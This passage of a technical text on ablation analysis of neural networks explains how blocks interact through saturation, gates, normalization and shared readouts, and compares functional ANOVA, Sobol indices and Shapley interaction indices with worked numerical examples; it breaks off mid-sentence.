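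Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured a similar release in transformers. In their task, the model chooses between two names. Some heads retrieve the correct name, and later "copy-suppression" heads lower its score. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads normally reduce the correct name's margin by 0.41 logits. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removed 0.32 logits of this suppression, because the suppressing heads had less signal to act on. Paths that run through a retrieval head and then a suppressing head have negative weight.

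### Saturating units

In a linear network, an ablation deletes some paths and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. If the units have a squashing function, the ablation can also change the weights of the remaining paths. *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules* (2007) derives the response of a recurrent network to a small, constant change in its input. This response is still a sum over all paths, but the weight of each path now includes the slope of the squashing function at the units along it. A unit close to its highest or lowest value has a slope near zero, so hardly any change passes through it, however strong its connections are.

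These slopes depend on the current activity, which depends on every block. Ablating A can therefore change the weight of a path that does not pass through A. The formula holds only for small changes, so it explains why additivity fails but cannot predict the size of I when an entire block is silenced.

Suppose one unit in the residual receives an input of 1 from each of two blocks, A and B, which are not otherwise connected. The unit adds a constant b, applies tanh and passes the result to the output.

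| Constant b | Both intact | One ablated | Both ablated | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0 | -0.56 |
| -2 | 0 | -0.762 | -0.964 | +0.56 |

With b = 0, either input alone brings the unit most of the way to its ceiling, so the blocks look like backups. With b = -2, the unit starts near its floor and moves far from it only when both inputs are present, so the same blocks seem to depend on each other. Reducing the inputs from 1 to 0.1 with b = 0 makes I only -0.002, because tanh is almost straight near zero.

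*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates the extreme case with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, and the output's slope is also zero.

Inside a loop, saturation can also turn a gradual dependence into a complete one. Suppose the two units each have a self-weight of 0.9, a cross-weight of 0.3 and a tanh. Together they amplify weak activity by a factor of 1.2 per step, until the tanh stops the growth and each unit settles at 0.66. A unit alone multiplies its activity by only 0.9 per step, so the activity dies out. After many steps, v(AB) is 1.32 and the other three values are practically zero, so I equals the whole joint loss.

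If the self-weight is 1.2 and the cross-weight 0.05, each unit can sustain activity without the other, and whole-run ablation gives a small positive I of 0.10. If the analyst instead silences the units only briefly and measures the output long afterwards, a unit silenced alone recovers, because the intact unit sends it a weak signal that the silenced unit's own loop amplifies. Each single loss is therefore zero. If both units are silenced, no signal remains to amplify, and the joint loss is total. I is then negative, even though the recovery depends on a connection between the units.

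Experiments on mice show the same pattern. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues silenced a part of the brain that holds a planned movement in memory. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the network quickly restored the activity that distinguishes one planned movement from another. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, that activity did not recover. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once and found that this robustness required a modular organization, in which each hemisphere kept its activity while the other was disturbed. The degree of modularity varied between mice. In the two-unit model, modularity corresponds to each unit having a self-weight large enough to sustain its own activity.

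### Multiplicative gates

LSTMs contain a further source of interaction, because their gates multiply signals instead of adding them. A memory cell with a forget gate f follows the rule

c(t) = f × c(t-1)

when nothing new enters it. The gate is a squashed sum with a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that block B writes a 1 into the cell at the start, and that block A holds the gate at 0.95 from then on. The cell belongs to the residual, and its content is the output. If A is silent, the sum that controls the gate is zero and the gate settles at 0.5. If B is silent, the cell stays empty.

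| t | v(AB) | v(B), without A | v(A), without B | v(none) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.598 |

Blocks A and B interact because A determines how much of B's content survives, even though neither block sends a signal to the other. For a single multiplication, the interaction I equals the change in the gate times the change in the content, here 0.45 × 1. The recurrent network applies the gate again at every step, which compounds the effect, and by step 10 almost the entire joint loss depends on both blocks.

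Unlike in a tanh unit, weakening the signals here does not make the effects additive, because halving B's content halves both I and the joint loss and leaves their ratio unchanged. The sign of I depends on whether A opens or closes the gate. If A instead holds the gate at 0.05, ablating A lets more content through, and I after one step is 0.05 - 0.5 = -0.45.

### Interaction through a shared readout

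Tanh units and gates let two unconnected blocks interact because the blocks' signals meet inside the network. The signals can also meet at the readout. Suppose that blocks A and B are unconnected, each sends the value 0.9 to the readout, and the output is the larger of the two values.

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A ablated | 0.9 | 0 |

Both single losses are zero, the joint loss is 0.9, and

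I = 0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0 = -0.9

A nonzero interaction term therefore does not prove that the blocks are connected. Béna and Goodman's 2021 networks have a readout of this kind.

A yes-or-no decision has a similar effect even if the signals behind it add. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) considers components that contribute to a common sum, whose sign determines the answer. It constructs pairs of inputs for which ablating any one component never changes the answer, but replacing any one component's activity with its value from the other input always does. The single ablations are harmless because the remaining contributions were already large enough to keep the sum on the same side of zero. This looks like compensation, although no component has reacted to the loss of another.

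Normalization is a less obvious way for blocks to interact. Many networks divide their state by its overall size before computing the output, so removing one contribution rescales all the others. Suppose A contributes 3 in one direction and B contributes 4 at right angles to it. The overall size is then 5, and a readout that adds the two normalized values gives 7/5 = 1.4. The readout is 1 with only one block left and 0 with neither. The single losses are therefore 0.4 each and the joint loss is 1.4, so I is -0.6.

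Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolated this effect in transformers. They ablated attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model where only the final normalization and a linear readout follow these heads. Removing a head that adds 0.5 to a logit of 10 would lower the logit by 0.5 if the normalization's divisor stayed fixed. If the divisor shrinks so that everything else grows by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69 and the logit falls by only 0.31. For one head, on the words where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the score of the correct word, although the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30% of the compensation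 they observed.

This evidence concerns a single normalization at the end of a transformer. A recurrent network that normalizes its hidden state would repeat the rescaling at every step, so each block's activity would depend on the size of the activity in all the others, even if no weights connected them.

Signals that never meet in a nonlinear operation should not interact, which can be tested in compiled transformers. A compiler builds these models directly from a written program and gives each variable its own subspace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them and measured the interaction between each component and the signals that bypass it. In 99 of the models, every measured interaction was below 0.00001. An interaction can only arise where one operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for instance when it compares two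 counts. Trained networks mix their signals far more, so interactions can arise in many more places.

The replay run described for the two-unit network helps to tell whether an interaction comes from a shared readout or from a connection from A to B. If no signal can travel from A to B, even through the residual, B goes through the same states whether or not A is intact, so forcing B through its original states while A is ablated changes nothing. In the example with the maximum, the output without A is 0.9 with or without the replay, so the interaction must arise at the readout.

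### Opposite mechanisms that cancel

Blocks that depend on each other can also have an interaction term of zero. This happens in the earlier linear two-unit network, with positive cross-weights of 0.05, if its output follows the sum of the units only up to a ceiling of 0.697. The ceiling introduces some redundancy because the intact network has more activity than the output can use.

| t | Sum of both units | Output, both intact | Output, one ablated | I without the ceiling | I with the ceiling |
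|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.548 | 0.697 | 0.590 | +0.37 | -0.48 |
| 10 | 1.197 | 0.697 | 0.349 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 13 | 1.027 | 0.697 | 0.254 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

At t = 10 each single loss is 0.349 and the joint loss is 0.697, as if the units contributed separately. The shared paths contribute +0.50 to I and the ceiling contributes -0.50. These cancel only because the ceiling has the right height for this step. At t = 5 the redundancy outweighs the shared paths, and at t = 13 the reverse is true. An I of zero at a single readout step is therefore weak evidence of independence.

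Large opposing effects can nearly cancel in trained networks too, as Gupta and colleagues found for single ablations. They compared six Pythia models of different sizes, ablating enough retrieval heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits. The margin ended up slightly higher than before the ablation, so the retrieval heads would seem not to matter if one measured only the output. Weaker suppression replaced nearly three quarters of the missing support, and stronger support from other components and the final normalization also contributed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The smaller model had much more suppression to release, 1.1 logits compared with 0.2.

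Such compensation can arise without being deliberately trained in. McGrath and colleagues observed it in language models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training so that a network learns to work without them. They also found that late layers lowered the score of the model's most likely word, another form of suppression that an ablation can remove.

The single losses are not enough to predict which mechanism will dominate. In a study of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the sign of I and found none. One candidate, the sign of the sum of the two single losses, was correct for two of the three sentences to which it applied, but three sentences are too few to support or reject a rule. A better reason for doubt is mathematical. To a first approximation, the sign depends on how the signal removed by the first ablation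 aligns with the directions to which the second component is sensitive, and neither single loss contains that information.

In the network with the ceiling, B's dependence on A is visible in the units' states but not in the output. At t = 10, unit B has a value of 0.599 if A is intact and 0.349 if A is ablated.

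## Splitting ablation effects with functional ANOVA

The interaction term I is measured in units of performance, so its size alone does not show whether it is large compared with the blocks' separate effects. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) puts both on a common scale. It splits a function of several variables into a mean, one effect per variable, and interaction effects that average to zero over a stated distribution. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. To apply it to ablations, the analyst treats the choice of which blocks to ablate as the function's input.

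### The mask as an input

A mask is a list with a 1 for each intact block and a 0 for each ablated one, fixed here for the whole run. For two blocks the mask is (m_A, m_B), and performance is

f(m_A, m_B) = v(none) + a m_A + b m_B + I m_A m_B

where a = v(A) - v(none) is what A adds when B is ablated, and b = v(B) - v(none) is what B adds when A is ablated. The four possible masks give back the four measured values. With both blocks intact, for instance, the sum is v(none) + a + b + I = v(AB).

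This formula takes the fully ablated network as its starting point. An analyst could equally start from the intact network and write x = 1 - m for an ablation:

f = v(AB) - L_A x_A - L_B x_B + I x_A x_B

The function is the same, but the effect of A is now L_A, which equals a + I. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) write a single function of two binary variables in four ways that appear to describe different kinds of interaction. Functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity by requiring each effect to average to zero. Computing these averages requires a probability for every mask.

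Let each block be intact with probability q, independently of the other. The average of m_A is then q. Writing m_A as q + (m_A - q), and m_B likewise, turns the product into

m_A m_B = q² + q(m_A - q) + q(m_B - q) + (m_A - q)(m_B - q)

Substituting this into f and collecting terms gives

f = mean + (a + Iq)(m_A - q) + (b + Iq)(m_B - q) + I(m_A - q)(m_B - q)

with a mean of v(none) + (a + b)q + Iq². The coefficient a + Iq is the average effect of A: A adds a when B is ablated and a + I when B is intact, which happens with probability q. The coefficient of the interaction is I for every q.

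### From components to variance shares

If the analyst runs the network with random masks, performance varies from run to run. Since m_A - q has a variance of q(1 - q), the variances of the three components are

V_A = (a + Iq)² q(1 - q)

V_B = (b + Iq)² q(1 - q)

V_AB = I² q²(1 - q)²

With independent masks they add up to the total variance. The Sobol index of the interaction is its share of that total. One factor of q(1 - q) cancels, which leaves

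S_AB = I² q(1 - q) / [(a + Iq)² + (b + Iq)² + I² q(1 - q)]

In the linear two-unit network with cross-weights of 0.05, v(AB) is 1.197 at step 10, v(A) and v(B) are each 0.349, v(none) is 0 and I is 0.500. For q = 1/2 the mean is 0.474. Relative to the mean, each unit adds 0.299 to performance when intact and subtracts 0.299 when ablated. The interaction adds 0.125 when both units are in the same condition and subtracts 0.125 otherwise. For the intact network the sum is 0.474 + 0.299 + 0.299 + 0.125 = 1.197. The variances are the squares of these effects, 0.0896 for each unit and 0.0156 for the interaction, so S_AB is 0.08.

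Because the formula squares the effects, a moderate interaction can have a very small share. In the Greater-Than circuit of GPT-2 small, a transformer, the joint loss from ablating MLP1 and MLP2 was 24% larger than the sum of the single losses. For these measurements, the formula with q = 1/2 gives an interaction share of only 1.8%.

### Why the share differs from I / L_AB

In the two-unit network, the ratio I / L_AB and the Sobol index grow together but approach different limits:

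| t | I / L_AB | S_AB at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| limit | 1 | 1/3 |

If two blocks have equal single losses and q = 1/2, then S_AB = R² / (2 + R²), where R = I / L_AB.

After many steps, a unit on its own retains almost nothing compared with the intact pair. If the intact output is rescaled to 1, the outputs with one or both units ablated are close to 0, as in an AND circuit. The whole joint loss then depends on both units being intact, so I / L_AB is 1. But the mask of a single unit still helps to predict the output. The output is always 0 when A is ablated and averages 1/2 when A is intact, because B is intact half of the time. The main effects of A and B and the interaction each have a variance of 1/16, or one third of the total.

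Both numbers are correct. An I / L_AB of 1 means that none of the joint loss comes from a contribution that either unit could make alone. The Sobol index of 1/3 is the fraction of the variation over all four masks that the best additive prediction would miss. It does not mean that the units supply two thirds of the output separately.

The Sobol index also loses the sign of I. Two blocks that can fully replace each other have an I / L_AB of -1, yet their share at q = 1/2 is again 1/3. This happens because, in the formulas of Lengerich and colleagues, AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions have the same size but opposite signs. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish dependence from backup using the share alone.

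*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) puts the two approaches in one framework. Its "baseline" version of functional ANOVA sets every removed variable to one fixed value. If that value is 0, meaning ablated, the interaction effect in the intact network is exactly I. The "marginal" version instead averages over a distribution, which gives I(m_A - q)(m_B - q), and the variance share follows from this.

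### Dependence on the mask distribution

The share can change greatly with q, although the network and its four measured values stay the same:

| q | Two units, t = 10 | Two units, t = 50 | Perfect backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| I / L_AB, for every q | 0.42 | 0.93 | -1 |

At q = 0.9, 18% of masks ablate exactly one block and only 1% ablate both. Nearly all the variation then comes from single ablations, which are not enough to calculate I. If at least one single loss is nonzero, the share is approximately I²(1 - q) / (L_A² + L_B²) as q approaches 1, so it falls to zero. For perfect backups, both single losses are zero and the share approaches 1.

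A share of 5% could therefore come from two units that depend on each other almost completely. The share means little unless the analyst also reports q. Reporting the four values of v is even more useful, because readers can then calculate the share for any other q.

The best value of q depends on the purpose. Setting q to 1/2 gives all masks equal weight, and Ferrere and colleagues note that functional ANOVA then coincides with Fourier analysis of functions of yes-or-no variables. But with many blocks, this setting typically disables about half of them, which may leave a network that can no longer do the task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, moved toward smaller ablations. Its main test used 256 masks that each silenced 32 heads, and a follow-up used 1,024 masks that each silenced eight.

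For a network trained with dropout, the rate used in training is another natural choice. But training with dropout may weaken the interactions under study. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) points out that an interaction among k variables survives dropout at rate p with probability (1 - p)^k. In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to recognize an extra class that depended on k added inputs. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3.

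### More than two blocks

With n blocks there are 2^n masks and 2^n components, including the mean. Ten blocks give 1,024 components, of which 45 belong to pairs. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive the general formula, which for a common q is

f(m) = sum over all sets S of c_S × (product of m_i - q over the blocks i in S)

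For a pair of blocks, c_S is the interaction term averaged over random masks on all the other blocks. A component with k blocks has variance c_S² [q(1 - q)]^k.

Marichal and Mathonet illustrate the formula with a majority vote among three players. In ablation terms, performance is 1 if at least two of the blocks A, B and C are intact and 0 otherwise. If C is ablated, performance requires both A and B, so their interaction term is +1. If C is intact, either A or B is enough, so the term is -1. The average over the states of C is (1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q, which is zero at q = 1/2. At that value, the three main effects and the three-way interaction each account for a quarter of the variance, and the pairs account for none, even though A and B interact strongly whether C is intact or ablated.

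Since listing every component soon becomes impractical, analysts often use sums of them. Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, define the two most common:

- The closed Sobol index of a set of blocks adds the shares of all components that involve only blocks in the set. It is the fraction of the variance that the masks on those blocks can predict.
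- The total Sobol index adds the shares of all components that involve at least one block in the set, including interactions with blocks outside it.

In the majority example, block A has a closed index of 1/4 and a total index of 1/2. The difference is the share of variance due to interactions that involve A. For the pair A and B, the closed index is 1/2 and the total index is 3/4, but neither isolates the interaction between them. Fumagalli and colleagues also list a superset measure, which adds the variances of all components that contain the whole set. For A and B, it is 1/4 of the total variance because it includes the three-way interaction.

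The total index of one block does not require the full list of components. It equals

q(1 - q) × (average squared effect of A) / (total variance)

where the average runs over masks on the other blocks. The analyst can draw random masks, run each one with A intact and with A ablated, and square the differences. In the two-unit network at step 10, the effects of A are 0.849 with B intact and 0.349 with B ablated. For q = 1/2 this gives a total index of 0.54, made up of 0.46 for A's main effect and 0.08 for the interaction.

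Total indices can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every block in it. Their sum is the mean dimension, the average number of blocks per component, weighted by each component's share of the variance. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and 1.5 in the majority example. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) applies this measure to the input features of a network.

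Sampling can also estimate individual components when only a few of them matter. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran a model on random masks with q = 1/2, fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results and extracted the components from the trees. They applied this method to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, and the researchers could remove more heads by accounting for interactions than by using an additive model.

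*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original ProxySPEX experiments needed 5,000 evaluations for every group of three layers. In a search for heads that matter for arithmetic problems, the paper's own additive method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. An additive model may be enough to find important components, but it cannot measure whether they depend on each other. Both results come from transformers. In a small recurrent network with up to about ten blocks, an analyst can usually run every mask and avoid the approximation.

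### Blocks that tend to be ablated together

Independent masks make the components orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different components averages to zero. Their variances then add without cross-terms, and the split is unique. This fails if A and B tend to be ablated together, for example because they contain neighbouring units and each simulated lesion covers a neighbourhood.

Suppose that A and B each add 1 to performance and do not interact, so I = 0. Each is intact in half of the runs, but their masks agree in 90% of runs. The variance of performance is then 0.9, compared with 0.5 for independent masks. Because A's mask predicts B's, it accounts for 90% of the variance on its own, and the same is true of B's mask. An analyst who calculates the interaction share as the remainder gets 1 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.8, an impossible value, even though the blocks do not interact. Fumagalli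 and colleagues prove that dependence distorts the interaction terms in this way, by adding covariances between effects.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. They require each interaction to be orthogonal to the effects of the blocks in it, but allow the effects of different blocks to be correlated. The variance then has a structural part, from the effects themselves, and a correlative part, from the dependence between variables. In the example, each block has a structural part of 0.25 and a correlative part of 0.20, so the two blocks together account for 0.9, and the interaction is correctly zero.

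If I is not zero, dependence changes the variance of the interaction. For two blocks, the construction of Ferrere and colleagues gives

V_AB = I² / (1/p11 + 1/p10 + 1/p01 + 1/p00)

where p11 is the probability that both blocks are intact, p10 that only A is, and so on. With q = 1/2 and independent masks, this is I²/16. If the masks agree in 90% of runs, it falls to about I²/44, although I itself is the same.

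In the extreme case, the analyst always ablates A and B together and measures only v(AB) and v(none). These two values are equally consistent with attributing all of the joint loss to A, to B or to their interaction. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the split is unique only if every combination of values can occur.

Ablating a fixed number of blocks per run, as in the study with 32 or eight silenced heads, creates a milder, negative dependence between masks, because ablating one block leaves fewer ablations for the others. If every block is equally likely to be chosen, the correlation between two masks is -1/(n - 1), or about -0.01 for 100 blocks. With only two blocks and one ablation per run, the correlation is -1 and the blocks are never ablated together.

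### Masks, activations and input features

Functional ANOVA usually describes how a model's output depends on its input features. For example, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals, in which the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. The distribution of such features comes from the data, where they are often correlated. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls functional ANOVA's need for independent inputs a major limitation. When the inputs are masks on internal blocks, the analyst chooses the distribution and can make the masks independent by drawing each one separately.

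An interaction between input features is not evidence of an interaction between blocks, because one block can compute the product of two inputs without interacting with another block. Blocks can also interact in a network with only one input feature, for example when each can compensate for the other's ablation.

*Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (2024) is a closer parallel to masks on blocks. It treats the modules of an optimization algorithm as the variables and the algorithm's performance as the function. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) applies the same mathematics to training examples, each included with probability p.

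A "Sobol" index for an internal component is not always computed over ablation masks. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the activity of one transformer component with its activity on a similar prompt. They divided the mean squared change in the output by twice the output's variance across prompts, then repeated the calculation with zero ablation. For the first MLP of GPT-2 small on a factual recall task, the index was 2.31 times as large with the swap as with zero ablation. The denominator reflects how much the output varies between prompts, whereas in a functional ANOVA over masks it reflects how much the ablations change performance, so the two indices are not comparable. A true Sobol index cannot exceed 1, and Guo and colleagues treat a higher value as a warning that the replacement may have pushed the model outside its normal range of activity.

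## Shapley interaction indices for three or more blocks

The four-run comparison leaves every block outside the pair intact. With three or more blocks, this can miss an interaction, because a pair's interaction term may depend on which other blocks are intact. Suppose that block A extracts a signal and that either block B or block C can pass it to the readout. Performance is 1 if A and at least one of B and C are intact, and 0 otherwise. With letters again naming the intact blocks, v(AB), v(AC) and v(ABC) are 1 and the other five values are 0.

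With C intact, the interaction term of A and B is

v(ABC) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(C) = 1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0

and with C ablated it is

v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(none) = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1

B contributes nothing without A, but an analyst who made only the first four runs would conclude that A and B do not interact, because C replaces B whenever B is ablated. For B and C, the term is -1 with A intact, because each can replace the other, and 0 with A ablated, because there is no signal to pass on.

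### The Shapley value and the pairwise index

Game theory has a standard way to average a player's contribution over all possible teams. The Shapley value of a block is the average change in performance when the analyst starts with every block ablated and restores them one at a time in random order. For block i among n blocks,

φ_i = sum over sets T of other blocks of |T|! (n - |T| - 1)! / n! × [v(T with i) - v(T)]

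where |T| is the number of blocks in T. In the example there are six orders. Restoring A raises performance from 0 to 1 in four of them, and restoring B or C does so in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. They add up to 1, the difference between the intact and the fully ablated network.

The Shapley interaction index does the same for the interaction term of a pair. Let I(T) be the interaction term of blocks i and j when exactly the blocks in T are intact among the others. The index is

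φ_ij = sum over sets T of |T|! (n - |T| - 2)! / (n - 1)! × I(T)

The weights give every possible number of intact other blocks the same total weight, and divide that equally among the sets of each size. With three blocks there is only one other block, so its two states get a weight of 1/2 each:

A and B: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

B and C: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (-1) = -1/2

By symmetry, the index for A and C is also 1/2. The sign of the index has the same meaning as the sign of I. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on computing such indices, describes a positive value as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy.

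### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the Shapley interaction index does not divide up a fixed total. In the example, the three Shapley values already account for the whole performance of 1, and the three pair indices add another 1/2. Their alternative, taken up to pairs, gives each single block the performance it adds to the fully ablated network and divides the rest among the pairs:

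single block i: v(i) - v(none)

pair i, j: (2/n) × sum over sets T of I(T) / C(n - 1, |T|)

Here C(n - 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n - 1. For three blocks, the formula weights the interaction term by 2/3 when the third block is ablated and by 1/3 when it is intact. The result is 2/3 for A and B, 2/3 for A and C, and -1/3 for B and C. No block achieves anything alone, so the single terms are 0 and the pair terms add up to 1.

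The unequal weights come from how the Shapley-Taylor index orders the blocks. The analyst puts all n blocks in random order and calculates the pair's interaction term, leaving intact, of the other blocks, only those that come before both members of the pair. C comes before both A and B in one third of orders. For the Shapley interaction index, the analyst first joins the pair into a single item, so C comes before it in half of the orders.

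### Pure interaction terms

Both indices are ways of sharing out the same underlying quantities. The Möbius coefficient a(S) of a set of blocks is the part of performance that requires every block in S and that no smaller set explains. For two and three blocks,

a(AB) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(none)

a(ABC) = v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(none)

In the example, a(AB) = 1, a(AC) = 1 and a(ABC) = -1, and all other coefficients are 0. The negative three-way term corrects a double count, because the two pair terms alone would give a performance of 2 with all blocks intact.

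For any mask, the coefficients of the sets whose blocks are all intact sum exactly to the measured performance. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the blocks in its set, so A receives 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3. The two interaction indices differ only in how much of a larger set's coefficient they assign to each pair inside it. For a set of r blocks, the Shapley interaction index assigns 1/(r - 1) of the coefficient to every pair, while the Shapley-Taylor index divides the coefficient equally among the r(r - 1)/2 pairs. With r = 3, the pair A and B gets 1 - 1/2 = 1/2 from the Shapley interaction index and 1 - 1/3 = 2/3 from the Shapley-Taylor index, and the pair B and C gets -1/2 and -1/3.

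In a linear recurrent network with zero ablation, a(S) is the total weight of the paths that visit every block in S and no other block except the residual. For example, the earlier two-unit network with cross-weights of 0.05 can be extended with a third unit, connected to the other two in the same way. At step 10, the output with all three units intact is 3. As before, paths that stay in one unit contribute 0.349 for each unit, and paths that visit exactly two contribute 0.500 for each pair, so paths that visit all three contribute the remaining 0.454. The interaction term of any pair is therefore 0.500 with the third unit ablated and 0.954 with it intact. For each pair, the Shapley interaction index is 0.727 and the Shapley-Taylor index is 0.651.

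Kaufman and colleagues used these coefficients to describe DNA repair in yeast. They had data on 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five genes, predicted the rest by regression, and kept only the largest coefficients. Every remaining term contains the gene *RAD18*, which therefore corresponds to block A. The three-way terms are positive, so the genes that depend on *RAD18* reinforce each other, whereas B and C replace each other. For example, the pair *RAD18* and *REV3* accounts for 0.26 of normal performance. Adding *RAD24* contributes another 0.17 through its pair with *RAD18* and 0.20 through the term that requires all three genes.

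Three-way terms also matter in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a non-recurrent network trained on biological data. Ablating two internal features together had on average 0.74 times the sum of their single effects, and ablating three from the same biological pathway had 0.59 times the sum. The paper concludes that redundancy, meaning a subadditive joint effect (a positive I), deepens as more features are involved. But pairwise overlap alone would lower the ratio further. If each single effect is 1, every pair overlaps by 2 - 1.48 = 0.52, and three features without a three-way term would have a joint effect of 3 - 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 0.48 times the sum. The measured joint effect is 3 × 0.59 = 1.77, so under this assumption there is a positive three-way term of about 0.33.

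Listing every coefficient is impractical for large n, but most of them may be negligible. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, found that 10 to 100 coefficients were usually enough to approximate a network's output on all masks. Their masks covered input variables, such as the words of a sentence, and it is not yet known whether equally few coefficients would be enough for masks on recurrent blocks.

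### Faith-Shap and the choice of axioms

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as one of approximation. They look for one term per block and one per pair such that, for every mask, the terms of the intact blocks and pairs add up as closely as possible to the measured performance. Faith-Shap minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, subject to an exact match for the fully intact and fully ablated networks. A mask with s intact blocks has a weight proportional to

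1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n - s)]

With three blocks, all six masks between the two extremes have equal weight. The best fit gives 1/6 to each block, 1/2 to the pairs AB and AC, and -1/2 to the pair BC. It misses each of the six masks by 1/6, for a total squared error of 1/6. An approximation built from the Shapley-Taylor terms matches the three single-block masks exactly but misses each two-block mask by 1/3, for a total squared error of 1/3. The pair terms of Faith-Shap equal the Shapley interaction indices here, but with four or more blocks they generally differ.

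All three indices satisfy three basic axioms. They are linear in v, they treat interchangeable blocks alike, and they assign no interaction to a block that never affects performance. Other axioms separate them:

| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for A and B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Value for B and C | -1/2 | -1/3 | -1/2 |
| Efficiency: block and pair terms add up to the total | no | yes | yes |
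| Recursion: the pair term follows from Shapley values | yes | no | no |
| Interaction distribution: single terms exclude interactions | no | yes | no |
| Best weighted fit to all masks | no | no | yes |

By the recursion axiom, the Shapley interaction index for A and B is the Shapley value of A when B is always intact, minus the Shapley value of A when B is always ablated. In the example, these two Shapley values are 1 and 1/2, so the index is 1/2.

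Each index can also obscure an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues point to the majority vote, where the Shapley interaction index of every pair is zero. With three blocks, a pair's interaction term is +1 or -1 depending on whether the third block is ablated. The index weights the two terms equally, so they cancel, as they do in functional ANOVA at q = 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index is 1/3, which shows that the pair interacts but not that the interaction changes sign.

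Tsai and colleagues give an example that counts against the Shapley-Taylor index. Their example uses people, but it can be restated with eleven blocks that achieve nothing unless at least two are intact. When at least two are intact, each intact block adds 1 to performance and each intact pair subtracts 0.1, so the blocks overlap slightly. The interaction term of a pair is -0.1 in the normal network and whenever at least two other blocks are intact. With all others ablated it is +1.9, because the two blocks then need each other to reach the minimum. The Shapley-Taylor index gives this unusual state a weight of 2/11 and equals +0.1. The Shapley interaction index is 0 and Faith-Shap is -0.091.

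Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that choosing among attribution methods means choosing which axioms to keep. Efficiency seems the least important of these axioms for evidence of interaction between blocks, since the analyst wants to know whether one block's effect depends on another and does not need to divide up a total. The Shapley interaction index is then a reasonable default, provided the analyst also checks whether terms of opposite sign have cancelled.

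### The merged-pair recursion

Researchers who study lesions reached the same index by a different route. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, was the subject of *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, and Kaufman and colleagues set out its extension to pairs. The analyst

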